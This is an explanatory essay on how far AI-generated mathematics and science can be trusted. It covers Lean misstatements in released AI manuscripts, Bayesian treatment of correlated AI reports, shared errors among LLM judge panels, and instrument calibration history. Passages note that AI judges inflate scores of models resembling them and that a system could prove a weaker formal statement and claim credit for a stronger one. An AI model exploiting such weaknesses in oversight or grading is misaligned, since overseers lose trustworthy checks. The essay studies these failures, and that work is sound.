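### The 722 manuscripts

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI posted manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematical problems, then withdrew three of them over a wrong sign. That mistake broke the argument of one manuscript, as well as a construction that both of the others relied on. A reader who took that construction as given could have found every later step in those two manuscripts valid.

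According to Xena, about 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, and none of the three withdrawn ones did. This is expected because Lean rejects a step that depends on a wrong sign. But all three withdrawals stem from a single mistake, so they are weak evidence of how error rates differ between papers with and without code. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 14 other proofs needed repairs, which they consider normal in research mathematics.

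A paper can have "some Lean code" without Lean having checked its main result. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, and for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did. One of the papers concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960. Its Lean code covers Corollary 5.4, which Xena calls an impressive achievement in its own right, but readers still have to read the written proof to verify the full conjecture.

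When the code does state the main theorem, someone has to compare it with the theorem in the paper. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena found that many of the papers had still not undergone the necessary tests, although it saw no reason to think they would fail.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

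Xena uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show how easy it is to misstate a theorem in Lean. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ if *n* is at least 3. An obvious way to write this in Lean replaces "positive whole numbers" with "natural numbers", but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, though the kernel would reject any attempted proof of it.

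That mistake is in two lines of code, and a mathematician who knows Lean would spot it. Other statements take far longer to read. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard library. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups, and the statement relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Some of these define the "sporadic" groups, which fit none of the regular families. Xena's author has not met anyone who claims to have checked those definitions carefully.

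Xena considers the proof by Axiom's system the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right. The proof does rule out some errors. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. But if the list contained an extra group, the theorem would be weaker, and the system could still prove it.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of thousands of mathematical statements written in Lean. Moalla and colleagues ran their system on 236 of these statements that were marked as open. The system settled eight problems and also found short, correct disproofs of several statements that did not match what mathematicians had intended.

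One of these was a version of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says, roughly, that a smooth four-dimensional space with the same general shape as a sphere really is a sphere. The Lean version did not require any two different points to have neighbourhoods that do not overlap, a condition mathematicians normally take for granted. Without it, the statement also covers some strange spaces that are not spheres, so it is false. The disproof is correct, but it does not show whether the original conjecture is true.

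The proof checker Lean can verify a proof, but it cannot determine which question a vaguely worded problem was meant to ask. In January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a proof for a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The AI system Aristotle had produced the proof in Lean from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that the wording on the Erdős problems website was vague, and that the proof settled one reading of it. Participants in the site's forum then worked out which version Erdős had probably meant. The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend the argument to that version, and the AI systems solved it too.

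Misstatements are common even when people write and review the Lean code. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people formalized and reviewed 50 theorems by hand, and AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the formal versions. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have fixed 291 misstatements. In nearly half of these, the person or AI system that wrote the code had misrepresented the source, for instance by leaving out a hypothesis. The project's developers regularly let AI systems try to prove or disprove its statements, and when they inspect the results, they mainly find misstatements. An unexpected proof of an open problem is therefore a good reason to check whether the formal statement matches the original problem.

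Many misstatements do little harm. An audit of 100 statements from the collection found 14 that did not match their sources. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard to prove as the originals, and four were impossible to prove as written. The other three were weaker than the originals, which is dangerous because a system could prove the weaker claim and get credit for the stronger one.

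It helps if people settle the statement before the AI system proves it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the Lean proof used a statement already in its collection, with only technical changes. Readers therefore did not have to rely on OpenAI's own translation of the problem into Lean.

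Readers still cannot assume that Lean has checked the paper's written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, accept that the theorem is correct but show that the Lean proof does not follow the written one. As a simple example, they gave a chatbot a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², when the correct factors are (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they asked the chatbot to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factors instead, so Lean accepted the proof even though the written argument was wrong.

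Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics, but this result concerns the hardest cases and is weak evidence of how often translations fail in practice. Their comparison of the two Navier–Stokes proofs is more informative. In one step, the written proof bounds the size of a function using four additional derivatives of another function, but the closest Lean result needs five, so the Lean result is weaker. They do not say that the written step is wrong. The four-derivative bound may well be true, but a mathematician who uses it as a premise is relying on something Lean has not checked.

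## What agreement proves when data and hypothesis share a source

Few scientific hypotheses can be checked with a proof checker, so people usually look for agreement instead. They see whether a measurement matches the prediction, a second run repeats the first result, or several AI models reach the same conclusion. Agreement is good evidence for a hypothesis if it would have been unlikely had the hypothesis been false. It is much weaker evidence if the claims that agree come from one system, or from several that share data or training, because a single mistake can then produce all of them.

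### What a successful prediction is worth

The rule about F predicted that compound X would survive heating. If the chemist heats some X in her own furnace and it survives, the result supports the rule, but how strongly depends on how likely X was to survive if the rule were false. The support is much weaker if nine in ten similar compounds survive that temperature than if only one in ten does, because X would probably have survived anyway.

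Bayes's theorem quantifies this. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the odds of the hypothesis by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose the chemist initially gives the rule a probability of 0.20, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the rule implies that X is certain to survive. If nine in ten similar compounds would survive even if the rule is false, the ratio is 1/0.9, or 1.1, and X's survival raises her probability to 0.22. If only one in ten would, the ratio is 1/0.1, or 10, and her probability rises to 0.71. Evidence that is equally likely whether or not the hypothesis is true has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

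Often, though, she has only the system's report that X survived. The ratio then also depends on how likely the system was to report this if X had not survived.

### A source that may be a yes-sayer

*Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) models evidence from an instrument that may not work. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) gives a simpler version, which is enough here. The source is reliable with probability *r*. A reliable source reports "yes" if the hypothesis is true and "no" if it is false. An unreliable source reports "yes" with probability *a*, whether or not the hypothesis is true, and is a yes-sayer if *a* is close to 1.

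If the hypothesis is true, a "yes" can come from a reliable source or from an unreliable one that happens to be right, so the probability of a "yes" is *r* + *a*(1 − *r*). If the hypothesis is false, only an unreliable source can produce a "yes", with probability *a*(1 − *r*). The likelihood ratio of one "yes" is the first probability divided by the second.

The hypothesis that X survives heating again has a starting probability of 0.20. The chemist thinks the system is 80% likely to be reliable (*r* = 0.8) and that an unreliable system would report survival 90% of the time (*a* = 0.9). The ratio is then 0.98/0.18, or about 5.4, and one favourable report raises the probability to 0.58.

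Suppose two more favourable reports arrive. If they come from the same source, either all three reports are reliable or none is. An unreliable source would give three favourable reports with probability 0.9³, or 0.73, so the ratio rises only to 6.5. If the reports come from three sources whose reliability is independent, the three ratios multiply to 161.

| Favourable reports | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the hypothesis |
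|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.20 |
| One | 5.4 | 0.58 |
| Three from the same source | 6.5 | 0.62 |
| Ten from the same source | 12.5 | 0.76 |
| Two from independent sources | 30 | 0.88 |
| Three from independent sources | 161 | 0.98 |

Ten reports from one source are weaker evidence than two from independent sources. The chemist mainly doubts that the source is reliable, and another "yes" does little to settle this, because a source that tends to say "yes" whatever the truth would very probably have said it too.

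An AI laboratory can easily produce what looks like the bottom row of the table. One agent reports that X survived, another analyses the data and agrees, and a reviewer agent approves the analysis. If all three agents run on the same language model, their agreement is probably much closer to the row "three from the same source", because one mistaken association in the model can affect them all.

### When one source beats two

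Agreement within one source is sometimes stronger evidence than agreement between two. If the chemist trusts the source much less (*r* = 0.3) and an unreliable source reports "yes" only one time in five (*a* = 0.2), one favourable report has a ratio of 3.1. Two favourable reports have a combined ratio of 9.9 if they come from separate sources and 11.7 if they come from the same source.

This is because the second report is evidence about the source. An unreliable source would give two favourable reports in a row only 4% of the time. The first report leaves her confidence in the source at 0.3, and the second raises it to 0.68. With two separate sources, she gets only one report from each, so neither can build up a record this way.

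Bovens and Hartmann prove that two sources are better than one exactly when 1 − 2(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) is greater than zero. One source can therefore be better only if *a* and *r* are both below one half. This means the chemist has to start out distrusting the source and think that, if it is unreliable, it will usually report "no".

For AI systems, *a* probably depends on the claim. Generative models tend to make plausible errors, so an unreliable system should report an expected result often and a surprising one rarely. Some evidence also suggests that models lean towards "yes" in general. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models to estimate the probability of "yes" on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. All three overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. These were older models, and they were forecasting news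 rather than chemistry results, but Bao and colleagues found that models seldom propose null hypotheses, which suggests a similar lean in science. If so, the chemist should give more weight to a report that F makes no difference than to a report that it does.

The exception also needs an unreliable source to answer at random each time. Claveau argues that unreliable sources in science are rarely like this. If an economist computes a correlation twice from the same data with the same software, she gets the same number twice, even if the number is a poor guide to what causes what. Claveau therefore treats an unreliable source as systematically biased. If its bias makes it give the same answer every time, a second "yes" adds nothing, and the ratio for *r* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.2 stays at 3.1 however often anyone asks. Two independent sources still reach 9.9, so the exception disappears. (It does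 not disappear for good. When Claveau allowed sources to be partly independent, he found cases in which more independence gave less support.)

Language models behave in both ways. They usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that invents a melting point may well invent a different one the next time. Asking several times is an easy way to catch that sort of error. But if the model learned a mistaken association between F and heat resistance in training, the mistake will probably affect every answer. The chemist's situation is then close to Claveau's version of the model, and *a* is also high for an expected result, so neither condition for the exception holds.

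### When there are too many successes

So far, all the reports have concerned the same claim. Laboratories more often test a hypothesis on one compound after another. Bovens and Hartmann show that in such tests, a second success from the same instrument can make the hypothesis *less* probable.

Suppose the chemist gives a probability of 0.20 to the hypothesis that F raises a compound's chance of surviving from 10% to 50%. She has little confidence in the system (*r* = 0.3) and suspects that, if it is unreliable, it reports survival 90% of the time. When the system reports that one compound with F survived, her probability for the hypothesis rises to 0.23. It falls to 0.22 after a second report of survival and returns to 0.20 after ten reports of survival out of ten.

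If the hypothesis were true, about half the compounds should have crumbled, and a reliable system would have reported ten survivals in a row only about once in a thousand tries. The yes-sayer would have done so about a third of the time. The ten successes are therefore good evidence that the system is a yes-sayer, but almost no evidence about F.

The perfect record does not count against the original report of forty survivors, because the rule there was that *every* compound with F survives, and a reliable laboratory would report no failures if that were true. It would count against the same report if the system had claimed only that F helps. The chemist can make this comparison without a furnace, by roughly estimating how many failures to expect and being suspicious if she expects some but the report has none.

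### How many independent reports ten are worth

An obvious remedy is to ask other AI systems. These will be only partly independent of the first, so it helps to have a measure of how independent they are.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics. If *n* reports have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

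independent reports. A correlation of 0 means that one source's errors tell us nothing about another's, and the formula gives *n*. A correlation of 1 means that all the sources err on exactly the same questions, and the formula gives 1. The formula rests on a fact about averages: the average of *n* equally noisy, correlated reports is as noisy as the average of this smaller number of independent ones.

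Ten reports with a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent reports. Adding more hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ. Here, even a thousand reports would equal slightly fewer than two independent ones. The same limit applies when people count several AI-graded evaluations as separate evidence that a system is safe.

### How often different models make the same mistake

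Researchers can measure the correlation between AI models, at least on questions with known answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used published answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards. Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, and a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong. On Helm, the models matched 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

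Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used another measure and also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, so that two good models don't count as similar just because both are usually right. It also uses the probability that each model gave to every option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group.

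Some shared errors may occur because a question has one very tempting wrong answer, which would attract even independent sources. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this with 38 models and ten sets of test questions. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to each question coincide. Pairs still shared errors more often than this estimate predicted, by an average of about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The excess was practically the same for models whose answers to open-ended questions differed most in meaning as for models whose answers differed least, so a person can't pick independent checkers by choosing models that seem to say different things.

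Kohli (2026) used the correlations between models' errors to estimate how many independent models a panel is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were worth 2.2 independent ones, and the best single model did about as well as the panel. The panel was unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items, and it was wrong on 9.1% of those. If the models had erred independently, that figure would have been about 0.02%.

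Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the standard was a human majority. But ambiguity doesn't fully explain them, because the panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 independent models on items where at least 80% of people agreed. People's answers overlapped less. Kohli estimates that ten human answers were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. Rewording the prompt or making the models' output more random barely changed the models' figure, and having them reason step by step before answering lowered it to 1.9.

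*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) repeated the measurement with newer models, which had to pick the better of two responses to a prompt. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right about 92% of the time. But the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so together they gave only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar loss for a panel that checked labels for online shopping. Its 21 judges, some of them the same model with different prompts, gave as much evidence as 2.6 independent judges.

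| Panel | Judges | Mean error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: models with various prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six frontier and five small open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

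Independent errors are useful only if the judges are also reasonably accurate. The last row shows that the weaker models' errors had little to do with those of the frontier models, with a correlation of only 0.07. However, the majority of the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the majority of the three strong models alone, at 93.3%.

A single average can also hide the pattern of errors. Hossain and colleagues created a test in which judges with a shared weakness were wrong together, by reversing the correct answers on items where those judges strongly favoured one response. The correlation between the panel's votes fell and its effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though its majority verdicts had become less reliable. The formula is therefore most useful as a warning against counting votes, and a high effective number doesn't show that a panel is right.

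Nobody has established why the models share so many errors. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) attributes them to training text. It asked four models from different companies the same ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems, and their answers departed from the expected rates in almost the same directions. All four were trained on much the same web text, but Spiro points out that models from different companies also have similar architectures and similar fine-tuning on human feedback. The cause matters in practice because, if it is mainly the text, a new architecture will not make a second model much more independent.

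None of these experiments had models judge new scientific hypotheses, where the correlations may differ. They could be lower, since the literature contains no popular wrong answer to a question nobody has asked. They could also be higher, because models with little specific evidence may all fall back on the same general expectations. Until someone measures this, a chemist who gets the same verdict from three leading models has better reason to count it as one or two opinions than as three.

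### A gauge checked against itself

Researchers often use one AI model to grade others, treating its answers as correct. Kim and colleagues tried this on questions whose correct answers they knew. The grading model gave inflated scores to models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. In the extreme case, a model graded against its own answers would score 100%, however many of them were wrong. Goel and colleagues likewise found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy.

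Philosophers call the underlying problem bootstrapping. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* recounts the standard example, which Jonathan Vogel published in 2000. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has never checked whether it is reliable. When the gauge reads "full", she believes that the tank is full, and she can also see that the gauge reads "full". From these two beliefs she concludes that the gauge is right on this occasion. She does the same thing for ten days, counts ten correct readings out of ten, and infers that the gauge is reliable.

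Her reasoning has clearly gone wrong, because she would have compiled the same record with a broken gauge. The likelihood ratio of her ten matches is therefore 1. Yet each step looks acceptable under reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process and the person has no reason to doubt it. Her gauge is reliable, so her beliefs about the tank are justified. She can see the dial, and drawing a general conclusion from ten cases is ordinary induction. In 2002 Stewart Cohen argued that the same problem affects any theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know that the source is reliable. He called it the problem of easy knowledge.

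One reply is to require that people know a source is reliable before they can learn anything from it. Roxanne's reasoning then fails at its first step, because she does not yet know that the tank is full. But nobody can test eyesight or memory without relying on eyesight or memory somewhere, so the requirement might leave people knowing nothing. *Easy knowledge*, a reply to Cohen, keeps the idea that people can know some things before knowing that their source is reliable, but questions whether the bootstrapping case, as Cohen describes it, is possible. McBride (2017), in *The Problem of Easy Knowledge*, also defends such basic knowledge.

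Others have accepted the conclusion and argued that Roxanne's reasoning is less bad than it looks. Kallestrup (2012), in *Bootstrap and rollback*, concludes that these attempts fail because the reasoning is still circular in a more general way.

Another response keeps reliabilism and restricts the reasoning. Jonathan Weisberg proposed ruling out this type of inference. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, object that a complete ban would also rule out good reasoning, and argue that fairly modest restrictions are enough. One natural restriction, familiar from the philosopher Clark Glymour's work on scientific evidence, is that the test must be able to go against the hypothesis. Scientists sometimes use a theory to interpret the data they test it with, which can be legitimate if the data could still have contradicted the theory. Roxanne's comparison fails this requirement because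 no result could have contradicted her hypothesis.

This last reply seems the most useful for AI-generated premises. General scepticism is hardly a threat here, because people have other ways to find out what happens to a compound in a furnace. Likewise, Roxanne could do a simple calibration by putting a dipstick in the tank, or she could drive until the car stops and see what the gauge reads.

The chemist can end up in Roxanne's position without noticing. She might test the system's model by comparing its predictions with her table of forty results, when only ten came from a furnace and the model estimated the other thirty. The predictions would match all thirty estimates because the same model produced both. Only the ten furnace results could have contradicted the model, and she cannot tell which those are unless the table marks them.

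## Whether AI systems can be trusted the way instruments are

A dipstick would settle Roxanne's question because it measures the fuel without using the gauge. Scientists have often lacked such an independent check. Early users of telescopes and thermometers had no better device to compare them with and could not explain how they worked, but still found good reasons to rely on them. If scientists can find similar reasons to rely on an AI system, the chemist does not have to follow its reasoning, just as she does not have to know the physics of her thermometer.

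### How instruments earned trust

In August 1609, Galileo took Venetian senators up a bell tower and showed them distant ships through his telescope. Anyone who doubted the view could wait a couple of hours until the ships were visible to the naked eye. This was a form of calibration, which means testing an instrument on cases whose answers people already know or can soon learn by other means. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, notes that Galileo kept improving his telescopes even though astronomers of the time did not know how their lenses magnified.

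However, Galileo wanted to use the telescope on the sky. After he demonstrated it in Bologna in 1610, a student named Martin Horky wrote to the astronomer Johannes Kepler that it worked wonderfully on Earth but gave false images of the sky, where some stars looked double. Horky's objection was reasonable, since nobody could travel to Jupiter to check whether it had moons. It became less convincing when other astronomers saw the moons through their own telescopes. The moons also had regular periods, which a flaw in a lens would be unlikely to produce.

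Biologists have the same difficulty with anything too small to see. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking discussed dark spots that appear in blood platelets under an electron microscope. To check whether the microscope had created the spots, biologists put the platelets on a tiny grid with lettered squares and examined the same squares under a fluorescence microscope, which uses light given off by the specimen instead of a beam of electrons. The spots were in the same places. Two unrelated physical processes would be very unlikely to create false spots in the same places.

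Thermometers were harder to test, because checking that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter requires measuring the temperature, which takes a thermometer. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang describes how the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault got around this in the 1840s. Regnault reasoned that thermometers of a good type should at least agree with each other. He calibrated them all at the freezing and boiling points of water and compared them at other temperatures. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, so they could not all be right. Air thermometers agreed closely, even when he filled them with air of different densities.

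Unlike Roxanne's comparison of her gauge with itself, this test could fail, and mercury thermometers did fail it. Air thermometers passed, but passing was weaker evidence than failing, because they might all have been wrong in the same way.

The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin collected these and other strategies in *The Neglect of Experiment* (1986) and later work. Experimenters can check that an apparatus shows an artefact they know is there, or change the object and see whether the reading changes as predicted. They can rule out known sources of error one by one. Sometimes the results themselves are evidence that the apparatus works, as the regular periods of Jupiter's moons were for the telescope, and sometimes a well-tested theory explains why it works. Franklin did not think any fixed combination of strategies guarantees a correct result.

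### When nobody knows the right answer

In 1969, the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space predicted by Einstein. His detectors were aluminium bars weighing more than a tonne that would vibrate slightly when a wave passed. He had one in Maryland and another near Chicago, and looked for moments when both vibrated at once. Other groups built similar bars and detected no waves.

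The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed the physicists involved, and in *Changing Order* (1985) he used their dispute to illustrate what he called the experimenter's regress. A good detector is one that gives the right result, but the right result depends on whether detectable waves are reaching Earth, which physicists need a good detector to find out. Weber could therefore blame the other groups' detectors, and they could blame his. Collins concluded that the experiments alone could not end the dispute, and that the physicists' judgments of one another helped to end it.

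Weber's critics calibrated the bars by sending electrical pulses of known energy into them, and showed that their method of analysis detected the pulses much better than his did. Weber replied that real waves might produce a different kind of signal. Collins concluded that a calibration test assumes that the test signal resembles the unknown one.

Franklin answered in 1994 that the physicists had rejected Weber's claim for good reasons. Some critics had applied Weber's method of analysis to their own data and still found nothing. A critic had also found an error in Weber's computer program that produced false coincidences. Weber had also reported coincidences between his bar and one at the University of Rochester, but the two laboratories had recorded their data in different time zones, so the signals he matched were more than four hours apart.

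These reasons seem sufficient to reject Weber's result, although Collins is right that calibration relies on an assumption of similarity. The time-zone error is especially strong evidence because people could recognize it without knowing anything about gravitational waves. It showed that Weber's procedure could find coincidences where there were none. But his critics could find such errors only because they had their own bars and access to recordings and programs, while the chemist has only a report.

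### The same tests on an AI laboratory

The chemist could calibrate the heat laboratory by giving it compounds whose behaviour other chemists established years ago. If it gets 40 out of 40 right, that is encouraging, but a system with a 7% error rate would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty. The system may also have read the answers during training, in which case the test measures its memory.

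Even an honest score applies only to questions like those in the test. The known compounds are the ones chemists have chosen to study, while the interesting hypotheses concern compounds they haven't studied, so Horky's complaint applies here too. The kind of claim also matters. Chemists have many known answers to "Did this compound survive?" but far fewer to "Does F cause heat resistance?", and Kosmos was right much less often about syntheses than about data analysis. In *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, Lee (2026) warns that scientists have a history of taking marks of credibility out of context and using them for unsuitable purposes. Lee is writing about AI tools that evaluate research, but a laboratory's calibration score could easily be misused in the same way.

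Users can correct for an instrument's errors if those errors stay the same, for example by subtracting two degrees from a thermometer that always reads two degrees high. But a neural network's errors can change abruptly when its input changes slightly. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, describes a 2018 experiment in which researchers designed a small, colourful patch that made image classifiers report a toaster, whatever else was in the picture. Because the researchers designed the patch to cause this error, the experiment does not show how often such errors happen by accident. Ratti gives a more ordinary example, in which a network uses non-medical information in medical images to classify them as cancer or not cancer. Such a network could score very well until a hospital changed how it labels its scans.

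Duede points out that training often produces many models with equally good test scores that behave very differently in use. A developer could therefore apply Regnault's method by training several versions of the heat model and comparing their predictions for new compounds. Wherever they disagree, at least one is wrong. Agreement is less informative, since even models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

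A second AI model is also a poor substitute for Hacking's second microscope. A furnace is a much better substitute, because heating a sample does not depend on anything a model learned from text. The AI laboratory contains a furnace and a thermometer, which an outside technician could calibrate in the usual way. She could then trust their readings as she trusts those of other instruments, but she would still have no such reason to trust the model that classifies readings as "survived".

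### A reliable process that nobody can follow

A process is opaque if its users cannot inspect or follow its relevant steps. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process *essentially* opaque if people, given their limits, could never know all the relevant steps. Many computer simulations are essentially opaque because they involve too many calculations for anyone to check.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that scientists can still be justified in believing a simulation's results. Their view, computational reliabilism, counts a simulation as reliable if it gives trustworthy results most of the time. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a good espresso makes the next one more likely to be good if it came from a reliable machine, but not if a bad machine made it by luck.

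Standard reliabilism does not require anyone to know that the machine is reliable, which is what lets Roxanne's bootstrapping get started. Durán and Formanek add a requirement that researchers have reasons for thinking the simulation reliable, and that the methods behind those reasons be reliable too. They name four sources of such reasons:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks whether the program solves its equations correctly. Validation compares the results with measurements of the real system.
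- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers see whether models with different structures give the same result.
- **Past use.** The method has a history of successes and failures.
- **Expert knowledge.** Durán and Formanek consider this weak on its own.

*From understanding to justifying* extends the approach to AI used to evaluate forensic evidence. It allows occasional errors as long as the algorithm is reliable overall.

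Validation against measurements seems to matter most in deciding whether to trust a system. Durán and Formanek illustrate robustness analysis with two simulations of an epidemic, one tracking individual people and the other tracking whole populations linked by travel. The models differ in structure but start from exactly the same conditions, so their agreement could not reveal a mistake in those conditions. Past successes are evidence of reliability only if someone compared the earlier results with something else. Durán and Formanek also admit that they cannot say where the chain of reliable methods ends. In practice it can end with a measurement that nobody has reason to doubt, provided the measurement does not come from the process under test.

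Duede argues that deep learning, the technique behind modern neural networks, does not resemble an instrument even to this extent. A Geiger counter works because radiation knocks electrons loose in a gas and triggers a detectable charge. Once users have found the conditions under which that process works, they can rely on it without a theory of it. A neural network has no direct physical link to the world, because its output depends only on the numbers someone feeds into it. A simulation has no such link either, but people wrote its equations and know when they apply. A network's rules form during training, so nobody can consult them to find out when they stop applying.

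Duede thinks a neural network is also unlike a human expert, even if it has reasons for its answers. Hardwig requires a chain of authority to end in evidence, and human experts meet this requirement by giving reasons that others can evaluate. Duede thinks a network's opacity prevents it from doing the same.

The remaining basis for trust would be an AI system's track record, which Rathkopf says reduces the question of trust to "an accounting exercise". Developers usually test a network on examples from the same source as its training data. Duede objects that this shows little about rare cases, which in some fields turn up surprisingly often. He still believes scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but he thinks the justification will be of a new kind, perhaps based on experiments on the networks themselves.

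Galileo's contemporaries had some reason to expect the telescope's track record on Earth to carry over to the sky, since the same glass bent light from ships and from Jupiter. A chemist has no similar reason to expect a network's rule for familiar compounds to hold for an unfamiliar class. Duede's argument is therefore most convincing when people use a system for a new job or on a new kind of material, and much less convincing when the system does the same job on the same kind of material and someone keeps testing it.

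### Who answers for an opaque system

Koskinen accepts that Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists use essentially opaque AI systems, but objects that a system's reliability does not provide a person who can take responsibility for it. Philosophers who study scientific collaboration generally hold that scientists must trust one another as well as rely on one another. Trust can be betrayed, as when a colleague invents data, whereas a climber whose rope breaks is only disappointed. On this view, scientists may use instruments they don't understand because someone else understands them and can take responsibility for them. Koskinen argues that this justification fails for essentially opaque AI, since even the developers cannot fully grasp how these systems work.

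Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that taking responsibility for a system can mean either fully understanding how it works inside or being able to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Peters thinks the second is enough. Parents are responsible for what a three-year-old does, although nobody fully understands the child's brain. Scientists don't have full insight into their own thinking either, which is why science has training, reporting guidelines and peer review. Developers and independent auditors could impose similar controls on AI.

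Peters also worries that Koskinen's standard would let companies excuse themselves by saying that nobody can be responsible for a system nobody understands. In a second reply, *Living with Uncertainty*, he argues that full transparency might be too much to require before trusting AI.

The comparison with parents shows that someone can be liable without understanding, but not that anyone should believe the system. If a child breaks a window, the parents may have to pay for it, but that is no reason to accept the child's account of how it happened. The chemist needs somebody who can vouch for the laboratory's results. Peters's second sense of responsibility includes making sure the system is reliable, but a developer or auditor can do this only by testing it. Norms can require these tests and make someone answerable for them, but they cannot replace the data the tests produce.

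### AlphaFold and the tests behind it

Jakob Ortmann's *Of opaque oracles* answers Koskinen by arguing that tested reliability is enough, so trust can rest on the people who tested a system instead of the people who built it. Nobody then has to understand everything the network learned in his example, AlphaFold2.

As with Galileo's ships, people could compare AlphaFold2's predictions with what they found out in another way, and the tests were unusually good. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues describe them in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021), having helped to assess the 2020 round of CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994. Laboratories determine the structures of proteins, for instance with X-rays, and withhold the results while teams predict the structures from the proteins' sequences. Assessors then score the predictions without knowing which team made them.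 AlphaFold2's predictions were often practically indistinguishable from the laboratories' structures.

However, AlphaFold2's reliability varies. It gives a confidence score for each part of a structure, and *High-resolution protein modeling through Cryo-EM and AI* says that scores above 90 generally go with accurate folds, while low scores often mark regions with no fixed shape. The review recommends checking predictions with physically different methods, such as scattering X-rays off proteins in solution. *Using AlphaFold Predictions in Viral Research* cites an estimate that 35% of more than 214 million predictions are very accurate and another 45% are good enough for some uses, but the remaining 20%, roughly 40 million, are not.

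Nobody has determined 214 million protein structures in a laboratory, so rating that many predictions has to depend on AlphaFold2's own confidence scores. Researchers had first checked these scores against known structures, so the scores are useful evidence for similar proteins. Without that check, relying on them would be bootstrapping.

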